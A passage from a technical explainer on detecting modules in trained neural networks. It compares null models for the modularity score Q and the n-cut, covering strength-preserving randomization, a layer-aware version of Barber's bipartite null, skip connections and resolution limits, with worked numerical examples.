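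The L2 penalty seems to have produced fragments in some of the trained networks themselves. Filan and colleagues retrained the networks whose n-cut was close to zero, which removes the most extreme cases but not the milder ones. In a network with an n-cut of about 10, an average group contributes a little over 0.8, so replacing two or three ordinary groups with fragments would lower the score by around 2 and leave it well above zero.

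That could explain an odd result for the small CNNs trained on MNIST with an L2 penalty. Before pruning, the networks averaged 8.050 and their shuffles 10.252, and all five networks scored below all their shuffles. After pruning, the networks averaged 10.754 and their shuffles 9.764, and no network scored below all its shuffles. Either pruning destroyed real modules or the earlier score came from a few fragments, and the averages alone cannot show which. Filan and colleagues conclude that L1 and L2 penalties have irregular effects and sometimes make networks spuriously clusterable.

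As a remedy for fragments, Zhang and Rohe describe adding a weak edge of weight τ/N between every pair of nodes before computing the eigenvectors. Here N is the number of nodes and τ is typically the mean degree. The added edges barely change a large, dense group, but they connect a small fragment much more strongly to the rest. In tests on 37 real networks, the smaller side of a two-way division typically grew from hundreds of nodes or fewer to thousands. The added edges are needed only to find the partition, so the analyst can still compute the partition's n-cut on the original graph.

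### Building a null model that preserves strength

The standard method for unweighted graphs is to swap edges. We pick two edges, i–j and k–l, and replace them with i–l and k–j if neither of these already exists. Every node keeps its number of connections, and after enough swaps the arrangement is random. In a layered network, both edges should come from the same pair of adjacent layers.

With weighted edges, swaps no longer preserve all the neurons' strengths. *A frozen rate operator from the complete larval connectome* (2026) applies swaps to a connectome, a map of the connections in a nervous system, attempting ten per edge. Every neuron keeps its numbers of incoming and outgoing connections. Each weight stays with the neuron its connection starts from, so outgoing strengths are also preserved. A neuron's incoming strength can change, because it may exchange a strong incoming connection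 for a weak one. Swaps also change nothing in an unpruned, fully connected layer, because every possible connection already exists.

Ansmann and Lehnertz (2012), in *Constrained randomisation of weighted networks*, give a method that preserves strengths exactly and works on fully connected networks:

1. Pick four nodes i, j, k and l at random. In a layered network, i and k should come from one layer and j and l from the next.
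2. Pick a random number ζ from the largest range that leaves no weight negative.
3. Add ζ to the weights i–j and k–l, and subtract it from j–k and l–i.
4. Repeat until the network no longer depends on its starting point. In their tests on small networks, about twice as many moves as edges was usually enough.

Each of the four nodes gains ζ on one edge and loses it on another, so its strength stays the same. In the two-by-two example, ζ can be anything from −1 to 4. With ζ = 2, the weights become 18, 2, 2 and 3, and the strengths are still 20 and 5.

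The best score of each randomized two-by-two network is 0.08 times the absolute value of ζ, which averages 0.136. The original network still scores lower than almost all of them, even though it has the same strengths. Its weights equal their expected values, while random weights deviate from them, and the search raises the score by fitting those deviations. A score below that of a null model that preserves strengths is therefore not evidence that a network avoids modules.

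This method changes the individual weights. Ansmann and Lehnertz point out that usually only the original network has both its exact strengths and its exact set of weights, so analysts have to compromise. Rubinov and Sporns (2011), in *Weight-conserving characterization of complex functional brain networks*, keep the weights and the number of connections exactly and the strengths approximately. The correlation between original and randomized strengths exceeded 0.9 for networks of at least 100 nodes and 0.95 for networks of at least 250. The sampler in *Approximate Conditional Sampling for Pattern Detection in Weighted Networks* (2021) instead lets the weights change. On a network of 1,000 nodes, it kept the strengths exactly and each node's number of connections to within one.

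### The configuration model and the choice of units

The null term in Q comes from the configuration model described earlier, which cuts edges and rejoins them at random. To generate networks with fractional weights from this model, the analyst first chooses a small unit of weight and replaces each weight with a whole number of unit edges.

Silva, Kojaku and colleagues (2025), in *Scale invariance and statistical significance in complex weighted networks*, show that the unit used to measure weights affects statistical significance. Suppose the null model's expected weight between two neurons is 4. With a unit of 1, the model places about four edges between them, give or take two, so the weight varies by about 50%. With a unit of 0.01, it places about 400, give or take 20, so the weight varies by about 5%.

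The Q of the real network doesn't change with the unit, but the Q of the randomized networks shrinks towards 0 as the unit gets smaller. With a small enough unit, any positive Q looks significant. This is a serious problem for neural networks, because their weights have no natural unit.

Silva and colleagues avoid it by randomizing connections and weights separately:

1. Randomize the connections with the ordinary configuration model, ignoring the weights.
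2. Draw a new weight for each connection from an exponential distribution, whose standard deviation always equals its mean.

If $d_i$ is the number of connections at neuron i and M is the number of connections in the network, the mean weight of a connection between i and j is

$$\langle w_{ij}\rangle=\frac{M\,k_ik_j}{m\,d_id_j}$$

The model places $d_id_j/2M$ connections between the two neurons on average. Multiplying this by the mean weight gives $k_ik_j/2m$, the same expected weight as in Q. Changing the unit multiplies all the randomized weights by the same factor, so it doesn't change their Q or its significance.

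In a fully connected layer, the method's first step, random joining, would give some pairs of neurons several connections and leave about 37% of pairs with none, so for unpruned networks it is better to skip that step and only redraw the weights. In the two-by-two example, the formula then gives the correct mean weights of 16, 4, 4 and 1.

The exponential distribution may also be a poor match for the real weights. The absolute values of normally distributed weights are less uneven than exponentially distributed weights. Reichardt and Bornholdt's correction for uneven weights would make the chance Q about 13% higher for the exponential null, so even an untrained network could look less modular than its null.

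| Method | Connections per neuron | Strengths | Individual weights | Fully connected layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directed edge swaps | Exact | Outgoing only | Kept | No effect |
| Four-edge moves | Can change | Exact | Change | Works |
| Rubinov and Sporns | Exact | Approximate | Kept | Only re-deals the weights |
| Weighted configuration model | Can change | Exact | Change | Depends on the unit |
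| Separate connections and weights | Approximate | On average | Change | Redraw the weights only |

A useful check on any randomization method is to plot each neuron's strength after randomization against its original strength, separately for incoming and outgoing weights. The two should agree closely. If the method preserves strength only on average, the neuron's mean strength over many randomized networks should match the original instead.

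### Separating the wiring from the placement of weights

*Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks* (2026) shows how much the choice of null model can matter. A neural network with a connectome's wiring appeared to have an advantage over random networks, but the advantage disappeared when each neuron in the comparison networks had the same number of connections as in the connectome network. Across five rewired networks, each trained with three seeds, the differences in loss were close to zero.

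When connections have weights, a null model needs to preserve more than the number of connections. Bertamini, Calamita and colleagues (2026), in *Is Newborn Wiring Special?*, studied human connectomes used as reservoirs, recurrent networks whose connections stay fixed while training adjusts only a linear output layer. Earlier studies had found that connectomes perform better than rewired versions of themselves and attributed the difference to the brain's wiring. But rewiring a weighted network also changes which connections carry the large weights.

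To separate the two effects, Bertamini and colleagues add an intermediate network, which keeps the original connections but re-deals the weights by the same rule as the rewired networks. Let S be the original network's score, $\bar S_\omega$ the average score of the intermediate networks, and μ and σ the mean and standard deviation for the rewired ones. Then

$$\frac{S-\mu}{\sigma}=\frac{\bar S_\omega-\mu}{\sigma}+\frac{S-\bar S_\omega}{\sigma}$$

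The left side is the usual comparison. The first term on the right is the effect of the wiring, and the second is the effect of where the weights are.

For 200 adult connectomes on a prediction task, the usual comparison gave an average advantage of 0.98 standard deviations. The wiring accounted for 0.70 standard deviations, and the placement of the weights accounted for the remaining 28% of the advantage. With two other rules for placing the weights, placement accounted for 56% and 75%.

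The 56% came from a rule that searches for an arrangement of the weights that reproduces the original strengths. In five connectomes, the strengths it produced had a correlation of 0.9998 with the originals. Even a null model that preserves strengths almost perfectly can therefore mix the two effects. The 75% came from a rule that gives the largest weights to connections between the strongest nodes. This rule is also meant to preserve strengths, but the strengths it produced had a correlation of only 0.88 with the originals.

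The placement of weights can also hide a wiring effect. When Bertamini and colleagues scaled the weights down to about half their usual size, the usual comparison showed almost no advantage (0.02), while the wiring effect was 0.27. On a memory task, five adult connectomes appeared to be 2.76 standard deviations worse than their rewired versions, but the wiring effect was +0.30. Bertamini and colleagues consider that memory score less reliable than the score on the prediction task. They recommend averaging at least 25 intermediate networks, because one random placement of the weights can shift the result by about a standard deviation.

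These percentages don't carry over to modularity scores. Reservoir studies rescale each network to a fixed largest eigenvalue, so shuffling the weights changes how strongly the network amplifies signals, whereas Q and n-cut don't depend on the overall scale of the weights. The decomposition still works for any score. If the null model rewires a pruned network and then shuffles the weights within each layer, the intermediate networks keep the pruned network's connections and only have their weights shuffled in the same way. The gap between the intermediate and rewired networks measures the effect of which neurons are connected, beyond how many connections each one has. The gap between the trained and intermediate networks measures the effect of where the large weights are.

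Rewiring a fully connected network changes nothing, so the whole effect comes from the placement of weights. The effect could still reflect real modules, because any modules in such a network must consist of differences between weights, but the analyst has to rule out unequal neuron strengths as the cause.

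## Correcting for layered architecture

The standard null term in Q preserves every neuron's strength, but it puts part of its expected weight between neurons that the architecture never connects, and therefore too little between neurons that can connect. As a result, blocks of adjacent layers can score as modules in networks with four or more layers of neurons.

### Whole layers as false modules

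Suppose all the weights within each matrix are equal, and every matrix has the same total weight W. Neurons in the same layer are then interchangeable, so the network has no modules within its layers. With four layers of neurons there are three matrices, so the total weight m is 3W. The first and last layers are each connected by one matrix, so each has a total strength of W. The two middle layers are each connected by two matrices, so each has a total strength of 2W.

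If layers 1 and 2 form one group and layers 3 and 4 form another, only the middle matrix crosses the boundary, so 2/3 of the weight lies inside the groups. Each group has half the total strength, so the expected share is (1/2)² + (1/2)² = 1/2, and Q is 2/3 − 1/2 ≈ 0.17. The number of neurons in each layer doesn't affect this result.

Deeper networks score higher:

| Layers of neurons | Groups | Matrices inside groups | Share inside | Expected share | Q |
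|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Two halves | 2 of 3 | 0.667 | 0.500 | 0.17 |
| 6 | Two halves | 4 of 5 | 0.800 | 0.500 | 0.30 |
| 12 | Three blocks of four | 9 of 11 | 0.818 | 0.335 | 0.48 |

The twelve-layer network has a total strength of 22W, with 7W in each outer block and 8W in the middle block, so the expected share is (49 + 64 + 49)/484 = 0.335. With 100 matrices and ten blocks, Q is about 0.81.

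Real networks have layers of different widths. If every weight in one of Filan and colleagues' plain MNIST networks were equal, putting the pixels and the first hidden layer in one group and everything else in the other would give a Q of 0.32. The earlier estimate for a random graph of the same density, which ignored layers, was 0.04, so most of the 0.32 comes from the layers.

Directed Q has the same problem because its null model also includes connections that skip layers. In the uniform four-layer network, the first half has an outgoing strength of 2W and an incoming strength of W, and the second half has the reverse. The expected share is (2 + 2)/9 = 0.44, so the directed Q is 0.22, even higher than the undirected score.

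### A null model that respects the layers

The correction starts with a null model for bipartite networks, whose edges all run between two sets of nodes. Barber (2007) derived it in *Modularity and community detection in bipartite networks*. The model sets the expected weight between nodes in the same set to zero and preserves each node's strength on average.

Let $k_i$ be the strength of node i in the first set and $d_j$ the strength of node j in the second. As in Newman's derivation, the expected weight is proportional to the product of the strengths, $Ck_id_j$. The sum over all nodes in the first set must equal $d_j$. Since the strengths in the first set sum to m, $Cmd_j=d_j$, so C = 1/m and the expected weight is $k_id_j/m$. This is twice the ordinary value of $k_id_j/2m$, because half of the ordinary null model's expected weight falls on pairs in the same set.

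For two-layer networks, any error in the ordinary score makes it too low. Suppose a group has a share a of the first layer's strength and a share b of the second layer's. The expected share of all weight inside the group is ab under Barber's null model and ((a + b)/2)² under the ordinary one. The ordinary value is higher by ((a − b)/2)², which lowers the score of groups with unequal shares of the two layers. With two groups whose shares are 60% and 40% in one layer and 40% and 60% in the other, this lowers the total score by only 0.02. *Refinement for community structures of bipartite networks* (2021) warns that the ordinary score's meaningless negative terms can produce systematically misleading groups.

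To extend Barber's null model to a deeper network, we apply it to each matrix separately. Let $W_l$ be the total weight of the matrix between layers l and l + 1. For neuron i in layer l and neuron j in layer l + 1, the expected weight is

$$P_{ij}=\frac{k_i^{\text{out}}k_j^{\text{in}}}{W_l}$$

Here $k_i^{\text{out}}$ is the total weight from neuron i to the next layer, and $k_j^{\text{in}}$ is the total weight into neuron j from the previous one. The expected weight is zero for all other pairs of neurons. This layered null model preserves each neuron's incoming and outgoing strengths separately, so it also avoids the false modules that arise when only their sum is preserved.

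The resulting score is a weighted average of the bipartite scores of the matrices:

$$Q_{\text{layered}}=\sum_l\frac{W_l}{m}\sum_s\left[\frac{w_{ls}}{W_l}-a_{ls}b_{ls}\right]$$

Here, $w_{ls}$ is the weight in matrix $l$ that lies inside group $s$, $a_{ls}$ is the fraction of that matrix's weight that starts at the group's neurons, and $b_{ls}$ is the fraction that ends at them.

Suppose layers l and l + 1 of the uniform network have $n_l$ and $n_{l+1}$ neurons, so every weight between them is $W_l/(n_ln_{l+1})$. Each neuron in layer l then has outgoing strength $W_l/n_l$, and each neuron in layer l + 1 has incoming strength $W_l/n_{l+1}$. The product of these strengths divided by $W_l$ equals the actual weight, so every partition scores exactly 0.

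A partition into whole layers scores 0 whatever the network's weights. If the two layers that a weight matrix connects are in the same group, that group contains all of the matrix's actual weight and all of its expected weight. If the layers are in different groups, the actual and expected weight within groups are both zero.

The layered score can't detect a division between early and late processing. Unusually little total weight in one matrix is only weak evidence of such a division, because rescaling ReLU neurons can also shrink one matrix and enlarge the next.

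### Both null models on the six-neuron network

In the six-neuron network, every neuron has a strength of 5 toward each adjacent layer, and the weights in each matrix total 10. Under the layered null, the expected weight of every connection is therefore 2.5. The four connections inside the two tracks total 16, against an expected 10, so the layered Q is 6/20 = 0.30. This equals the ordinary Q because each track has half the strength of every layer.

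The null models disagree after the earlier rescaling of neuron 3 by 10 and neuron 4 by 0.1.

| Network | Partition | Ordinary Q | Layered Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Tracks | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Original | Across the tracks | 0 | 0 |
| Original | Whole layers | −0.375 | 0 |
| Rescaled | Tracks | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| Rescaled | Across the tracks | 0.49 | 0 |

The false division across the tracks no longer gets a higher layered score than the real tracks. But the score of the real tracks has fallen from 0.30 to 0.01, although the network computes the same function. In each matrix, one hidden neuron's connections now hold nearly all the weight, so the neurons' strengths predict almost every weight. The analyst still has to fix the scale of the hidden neurons before building the graph.

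### Searching with the layered null

Finding the best score is still hard after we correct the null model. *Maximizing Barber's bipartite modularity is also hard* (2013) proves that finding the best bipartite score is NP-hard, and so is finding the best layered score, since it includes the bipartite score as its two-layer case. Louvain still works as a heuristic if we replace the expected weights in its calculations with those from the corrected null model.

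Barber's algorithm, BRIM, fixes the groups of one set of nodes and finds the best group for each node in the other set by comparing a few sums. It can choose each node's group separately because nodes in the same set don't affect one another's best choice. The algorithm alternates between the two sets until nothing improves.

The same method works for a plain layered network if it alternates between odd and even layers. In the six-neuron network, suppose hidden neurons 3 and 4 start in different groups. Joining neuron 3's group gives input 1 a surplus of 4 − 2.5 = 1.5, while joining neuron 4's group gives it a deficit of 1.5, so input 1 joins neuron 3's group. The other inputs and outputs also join the groups of their own tracks.

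BRIM's result depends on the starting groups, so it needs several runs. The layered score also needs randomized networks for comparison. Ansmann and Lehnertz's four-edge moves can generate them if each move stays within one matrix.

### What is proved for bipartite graphs

A uniform two-layer network, in which all weights are equal, is a complete bipartite graph: every node in one set connects to every node in the other. The maximum ordinary Q of such a graph is 0. A uniform three-layer network is also complete bipartite, with the inputs and outputs in one set and the hidden neurons in the other. False modules in uniform networks therefore first appear at four layers, where the first and last layers are in opposite sets but have no connections between them.

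In *On graphs with modularity zero or near-zero*, McDiarmid and Skerman (2023) study how much a graph has to change before its maximum Q becomes positive. For a complete bipartite graph with at least two nodes in each set, deleting one edge is enough. Adding one edge is also enough, except in a few very small graphs. Complete graphs, in which every pair of nodes has an edge, are much more robust. With 100 nodes, it takes at least 51 deletions to make the maximum positive.

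The smallest example has two inputs, two outputs and four equal weights. Pruning one connection leaves a path of four nodes, whose maximum Q is 1/6, the same as for the two halves of the uniform four-layer network. Two of the three remaining connections lie inside the groups, against an expected share of 4/9 under the bipartite null, so Barber's Q is higher, at 2/9 (0.22).

A pruned network will therefore almost always have a positive score under either null model. In larger networks, though, one deletion barely changes the maximum ordinary Q.

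### Layer-wise shuffles and the number of groups

The n-cut has no null term to correct, but it also favours groups made of whole layers. In the uniform six-layer network, each half has a strength of 5W and a weight of W leaving it, so the n-cut is 1/5 + 1/5 = 0.40. A random split of the neurons into two groups would score about 1.

A layer-wise shuffle keeps the total weight of each matrix, so any partition into whole layers has the same n-cut and the same Q in the trained network and in all of its shuffles. This is also true of topology-preserving shuffles.

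This helps explain how the results of Filan and colleagues depend on the number of groups. Each cell in the table gives the average n-cut of ten pruned networks, then the average for their shuffles. The number in brackets is how many of the ten networks scored below all 320 of their shuffles.

| Groups | MNIST, no dropout | MNIST, dropout | Fashion-MNIST, no dropout | Fashion-MNIST, dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
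| 2 | 0.333 / 0.330 (0) | 0.332 / 0.323 (0) | 0.319 / 0.313 (0) | 0.312 / 0.312 (0) |
| 4 | 2.000 / 2.042 (7) | 1.840 / 2.039 (10) | 1.880 / 1.992 (10) | 1.726 / 2.013 (10) |
| 7 | 4.556 / 4.710 (10) | 4.222 / 4.712 (10) | 4.351 / 4.613 (10) | 4.079 / 4.663 (10) |
| 10 | 7.137 / 7.397 (10) | 6.688 / 7.421 (10) | 6.975 / 7.257 (9) | 6.460 / 7.339 (10) |

Filan and colleagues conjecture that their findings hold for any number of groups that isn't too small, but they don't explain why the results differ with two groups. The explanation suggested earlier, that the best two-way division follows a boundary between layers, is an inference supported by simple arithmetic.

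If every matrix has the same average absolute weight, the lowest n-cut for two blocks of whole layers comes from separating the pixels and first hidden layer from the rest. This cuts a matrix with 65,536 of the network's 399,872 weights. In units of the average absolute weight, the two groups have strengths of 466,944 and 332,800, so the n-cut is 65,536/466,944 + 65,536/332,800 = 0.337. The observed n-cuts for two groups are between 0.312 and 0.333 in both trained and shuffled networks.

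With four groups, the best division into whole layers has an n-cut of 2.48 under the same assumption. The trained networks averaged between 1.73 and 2.00, so the search must have found better partitions by dividing layers. The n-cut of such a partition depends on which neurons each weight connects, which a shuffle changes. The network has only six layers, so any partition into seven or more groups must divide at least one of them.

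With two groups, the trained and shuffled scores don't match exactly. If all the partitions followed layer boundaries, every trained network would score the same as its shuffled versions. The shuffled networks scored up to 0.009 lower on average, so the search must sometimes have moved neurons across a boundary. Counting the neurons from each layer in each group would test the explanation directly.

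A comparison using two groups can therefore miss real modules. If two tracks of equal strength ran through all the layers, each would have to send less than about 17% of its connection weight to the other for the split between them to have an n-cut below 0.337. Tracks with more weight between them could be far from random and still go undetected, because the search would divide both the trained network and its shuffles at a boundary between layers instead.

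### Modules cut into pieces

Maximizing Q under the ordinary null model can also split modules that run through the whole network. Suppose a uniform six-layer network consists of two separate tracks. If each track is a group, all the weight lies inside the groups and the expected share is 1/2, so Q is 1 − 1/2 = 0.50. If we cut both tracks in the middle, 4/5 of the weight remains inside the four groups and the expected share falls to 1/4, so Q rises to 0.55 and a search for the highest Q will cut the tracks.

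Under the layered null, the whole tracks still score 0.50, but cutting them lowers the score to 0.40 because the middle matrix no longer contributes. More generally, cutting a group between two layers can raise the layered score only if the group has less weight in the matrix between those layers than its node strengths predict.

*Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, by Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle, reports this failure in reinforcement-learning networks that controlled agents moving around small grids. Each network had two hidden layers of 32 neurons. Penalising long connections and then pruning produced modules that ran from the inputs to the outputs and were visible in drawings of the networks. Standard Louvain often split these modules between layers or grouped neurons around an input that several modules shared.

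In a network with only four layers of neurons, depth alone wouldn't cause such cuts, but an uneven distribution of weight across layers can. If every matrix has the same total weight, two separate tracks have a Q of 0.50 when left whole and 0.42 when each is cut in half. But if the outer matrices have equal weight and the middle one has less than a quarter of the total, cutting the tracks at the middle matrix raises Q.

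Soligo and colleagues keep Louvain's ordinary null model and repair its partition afterwards:

1. Run Louvain on the weight graph without the input neurons, then add each input to the group with which it has the strongest connection.
2. Build a second graph from correlations between the neurons' activity, and group its neurons in the same way. This graph can link neurons in any layers.
3. Score the weight-based partition by adding its isolation to its adjusted Rand index with the activity-based partition. A group's isolation is its internal weight divided by the sum of its internal weight and the weight leaving it. The isolation of a partition is the average over its groups, or zero if there is only one group.
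4. Merge the two adjacent groups that raise this score most, and repeat until no merge raises it.

The table averages the published results over eight strengths of the connection penalty, with ten training runs for each strength in each of three tasks.

| Method | Isolation | Adjusted Rand index with activity groups |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Louvain | 0.72 | 0.31 |
| Inputs added afterwards | 0.76 | 0.34 |
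| Standard Louvain, then merging | 0.89 | 0.65 |
| Inputs added afterwards, then merging | 0.92 | 0.63 |

Merging raised the scores from 0.723 to 0.891 and from 0.314 to 0.651. Soligo and colleagues report these gains as 16.8% and 33.7%, which are differences in score rather than relative increases. Adding the inputs afterwards made little difference on average, but it mattered more in a task where two modules needed the same input, which indicated which of two keys the agent should reach. At the strongest penalty in that task, the adjusted Rand index was 0.29 with merging alone and 0.65 with both changes.

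These gains are weaker evidence than they look, because the merging step directly maximizes the sum of the two measures. Isolation also has no correction for layers. The two halves of a uniform six-layer network have an isolation of 2/3, the same as the tracks in the six-neuron network, so the improvement in isolation doesn't show that the merged groups are better modules.

Changing the groups' weights is a more independent test. In one network that moved an agent in three dimensions, setting all the parameters of one group to a large negative value reduced forward and backward moves by 83%. In a network for the key task, the same change to another group reduced up and down moves by 95%. These results link the detected groups to particular functions. But Soligo and colleagues don't report the same test on the groups from standard Louvain, so we can't tell how much the correction improved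 on it.

The repair also requires recorded activity. The layered null would remove one cause of the cuts without such data, but Soligo and colleagues didn't test it.

### Clustering one layer at a time

Another way to avoid false modules made of whole layers is to group the neurons in each layer separately. Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025), in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, group neurons that receive their input from the same sources:

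1. For each neuron in a layer, list the absolute values of its incoming weights and divide them by the square root of their sum of squares.
2. Calculate the similarity of two neurons by multiplying their lists entry by entry and adding the results. The similarity is 1 if the lists are identical and 0 if the neurons share no inputs.
3. Treat the similarities as edge weights and apply spectral clustering to the layer.
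4. Sort the eigenvalues from smallest to largest and find the biggest gap between neighbours. The number of eigenvalues before the gap is the number of modules.

Qian and colleagues tested the method on networks with four inputs and four outputs, where each output depended on only one input. A network that keeps these tasks separate should have four eigenvalues near 0 in each hidden layer and the rest near 1. This pattern appeared when training added noise that grew with the neurons' activity, but not when the noise had the same size for every neuron.

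In the six-neuron network, the hidden neurons have incoming weights of (4, 1) and (1, 4), so their similarity is (4 + 4)/17 = 0.47. The eigenvalues are 0 and 0.64. The second would be 0 if the neurons shared no inputs and 1 if their incoming weights were identical, so the tracks are only partly separate by this measure.

The method doesn't rely on an expected weight between layers, which could be wrong, and it doesn't need the number of modules fixed in advance. Dividing by the size of the incoming weights also removes the effect of rescaling the neurons being grouped, but not the effect of rescaling the neurons that send them signals. In the rescaled six-neuron network, almost all the weight into both outputs comes from neuron 4. The outputs' similarity rises from 0.47 to 0.999, so that layer's clustering barely shows the two tracks.

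Linking neurons by shared inputs also discards information. Two hidden neurons with the same inputs end up in the same group even if they send their outputs to different parts of the network. Barber similarly objects to replacing a bipartite network with links among the nodes in one of its sets.

The method returns separate groups for each layer, so finding a module that spans the network requires another step, such as comparing the weight between groups in adjacent layers with the weight expected under the layered null model. The largest eigenvalue gap doesn't measure statistical significance, so testing for it still requires repeating the procedure on randomized networks.

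### Skip connections

Some networks have skip connections, which carry signals past one or more layers. If these connections have learned weights, the layered null can include them by giving each pair of layers they connect its own weight matrix. For a skip from layer 1 to layer 3, the expected weight between two neurons is the layer 1 neuron's outgoing strength in that matrix times the layer 3 neuron's incoming strength, divided by the matrix's total weight. Partitions into whole layers still score 0.

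Skip connections can also reduce the error in ordinary Q. In a network of four equally wide layers, with equal weights between adjacent layers, the split into two halves scores 0.17. Adding connections of the same weight from layer 1 to layer 3 and from layer 2 to layer 4 leaves layers 1 and 4 as the only two with no connections between them. The graph is then complete multipartite, meaning that its nodes form sets with every possible edge between different sets and none within a set. McDiarmid and Skerman list such graphs among those with a maximum Q of 0, so the two halves no longer score 0.17.

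The same applies if every layer connects equally to every later one. Wang's graph of GPT-2's attention heads is closer to this case, since heads in any two different layers can be linked. Of the 10,296 pairs among its 144 heads, only 792 (8%) are in the same layer and so cannot be linked. The ordinary null model is therefore much less wrong for this graph than for a plain layered network, though a layered version would also account for differences in the number of links between particular pairs of layers.

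Many image networks use skip connections without learned weights, which add each channel's earlier output to the same channel in a later layer. Including these connections as edges in the graph can create modules that training did not produce. Suppose they make up 10% of the weight between two layers of equal width, and the learned weights are all equal. Dividing the channels in both layers into ten equal groups by channel number puts all the skip weight and a tenth of the learned weight inside groups, which is 0.19 of the total. The expected share under Barber's null model is 0.10, so Q is 0.09 even though the division is arbitrary.

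To prevent this, the null model should keep the fixed links in place and randomize only the learned weights. The actual and expected weights of the fixed links then cancel. Shuffling must also leave these links in place, or the trained network may score higher than its shuffled versions only because shuffling removed part of the architecture.

Filan and colleagues tested three ResNets, image networks built around skip connections, and found that each had a lower n-cut than its shuffles. The n-cut was 4.125 for ResNet-50 and 4.185 for its shuffles, and 7.90 for ResNet-18 and 8.51 for its shuffles. The paper doesn't explain how the graphs represent skip connections, so it is hard to tell whether the comparison treats the architecture the same way in the original and shuffled networks.

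## Resolution limits: modules too small to be seen and too large to stay whole

Even with the right null model and a perfect search, the partition with the highest Q can be wrong. Maximizing Q can merge small modules that are clearly separate and split large ones that have no internal divisions. Both errors arise because Q compares each group with the whole network, so the highest-scoring grouping of a few neurons depends partly on connections elsewhere.

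### When merging two groups raises Q

Suppose two groups have total strengths $K_1$ and $K_2$ and a weight of $w_{12}$ between them. Merging them raises the share of weight inside groups by $w_{12}/m$. It also raises the expected share, from $(K_1/2m)^2+(K_2/2m)^2$ to $((K_1+K_2)/2m)^2$. The difference between these is $K_1K_2/2m^2$, so Q changes by

$$\Delta Q=\frac{w_{12}}{m}-\frac{K_1K_2}{2m^2}$$

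*Quantum Community Detection for Data Analysis* (Soloviev, Coyle and colleagues, 2026) gives the condition in the same form. Merging two groups raises Q whenever $w_{12}$, the weight between them, is greater than $K_1K_2/2m$, the weight expected under the null model. Merging the two tracks of the six-neuron network lowers Q because the weight between them is 4 and the expected weight is 20×20/40 = 10.

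The expected weight between these two groups has the total weight m in its denominator, so adding connections elsewhere in the network lowers it. For small groups in a large network, it falls below the weight of a single connection. Mariani, Palazzi and colleagues (2020) explain in *Absence of a resolution limit in in-block nestedness* that one connection between the groups then exceeds the weight expected by chance, so merging them raises Q.

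Fortunato and Barthélemy illustrate this resolution limit with a ring of 30 cliques, each a group of five nodes that all connect to one another. Each clique has ten internal connections and a single connection to the next clique, so the network has 30×11 = 330 connections. The strength of each clique, which is the sum of its nodes' degrees, is 22. The expected number of connections between neighbouring cliques is 22²/660 = 0.73. The actual number is 1, so grouping the cliques in pairs raises Q from 0.876 for the true partition to 0.888.

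In a ring of 20 such cliques, the expected number is 22²/440 = 1.1, so the cliques stay separate. *Null-adjusted persistence function for high-resolution community detection* (2025) gives the general tipping point as 2(k + 1) cliques, where k is the number of connections inside each one. Here that is 22 cliques.

The two partitions of the larger ring differ in Q by only 0.012, so the resolution limit has little effect on whether the ring counts as modular. But it leads the analyst to find 15 modules instead of the true 30.

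### How small is too small

The size at which groups merge depends on how well separated they are. Suppose two groups each have w internal connections, one connection to each other and one to the rest of the network. Each has a strength of 2w + 2, so merging them raises Q if

$$1>\frac{(2w+2)^2}{2m},\quad\text{or}\quad w<\sqrt{\frac m2}-1$$

Fortunato and Barthélemy drop the 1 and give the scale as √(L/2), where L is the number of connections. This is the best case because the groups are about as separate as they can be while still connected.

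At the other extreme, they consider two groups, each with twice as many external connections as internal ones. Half of each group's strength then leads out, the most they allow for a module. If nearly all the external connections run between the two groups, each has a strength of 4w and the weight between them is 2w. Merging them raises Q if 2w > (4w)²/2m, that is, if w < m/4.

The upper scale is an extreme case. Two groups with m/4 internal connections each and m/2 between them would make up the whole network, and dividing it this way would score 0, so there would be no real modules to miss. For groups between the two extremes, the limit depends on how many connections they share with each other and with the rest of the network.

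A group found by a search could be two smaller modules joined by a single link if it has fewer than about √(2m) internal connections, where m is the number of connections in the whole network. Fortunato and Barthélemy estimated that over 95% of the groups in a published partition of a network of 409,687 Amazon products were below this size. Larger groups can also contain smaller modules that the search missed, but only if those modules are less clearly separated than two modules joined by a single link.

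### Circuits in a pruned image classifier

Pruning 90% of the weights in Filan and colleagues' plain MNIST network leaves about 40,000 connections. If we weight these equally, the lower scale is √20,000, or about 141 internal connections.

Suppose the network contains two small circuits, each with one connection to the other and one to the rest of the network.

| Internal connections per circuit | Strength of each | Expected connections between them | Actual | Change in Q from merging |
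|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 202 | 0.51 | 1 | +0.000012 |
| 150 | 302 | 1.14 | 1 | −0.000004 |

Maximizing Q merges the two circuits of 100 connections but keeps the two circuits of 150 separate. Merging or separating either pair changes Q far less than Q varies between runs of a typical search. For example, Q for GPT-2's attention heads varied by about 0.02 over ten seeds. A search can therefore group either pair incorrectly and still return a partition with Q very close to the maximum.

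Circuits in a real network are unlikely to be this isolated. If pruning removes 90% of each weight matrix, an average pixel keeps about 26 connections, and average neurons in the four hidden layers keep about 104, 51, 51 and 27. A circuit of five pixels and five neurons from each hidden layer, with all 100 possible connections between adjacent layers intact, would then have a total strength of about 1,300. Under the null model, the expected number of internal connections is about 11, so the circuit has roughly nine times as many as expected. But the expected number of connections between two such circuits is only 21, so maximizing Q merges them if they share 25.

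The layered null model has a resolution limit too. Suppose each isolated circuit has 100 connections, with 25 in each of the first four matrices. The expected number of connections between the circuits rises from 0.51 to between 0.6 and 0.7, because the layered null gives no weight to impossible pairs. This lowers the threshold from about 141 internal connections to about 125. The circuits are still below it, so maximizing the layered score still merges them.

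Weights can raise or lower the limit. Berry, Hendrickson and colleagues (2009), in *Tolerating the Community Detection Resolution Limit with Edge Weighting*, show that if the connections between modules have weight ε, modules may merge when their internal weight is below

$$\sqrt{\frac{m\varepsilon}{2}}-\varepsilon$$

In the pruned network, where the average weight is 1, this limit is 140 if the links between circuits also have a weight of 1. It falls to 45 if those links have a weight of 0.1 and rises to 279 if they have a weight of 4. Small circuits are therefore easier to find when the links between them are weak.

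*Dynamic reconfiguration of human brain networks during learning* (2010) notes that the resolution limit matters most in large, sparse, unweighted networks and much less in small, dense, weighted ones. The merging condition explains why. In a fully connected layer, both the actual and the expected weight between two groups grow with the number of neurons in each, so making the groups smaller does not favour merging. In a sparse, unweighted network, the actual weight between two connected groups is at least 1, however small the groups are.

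### The resolution parameter

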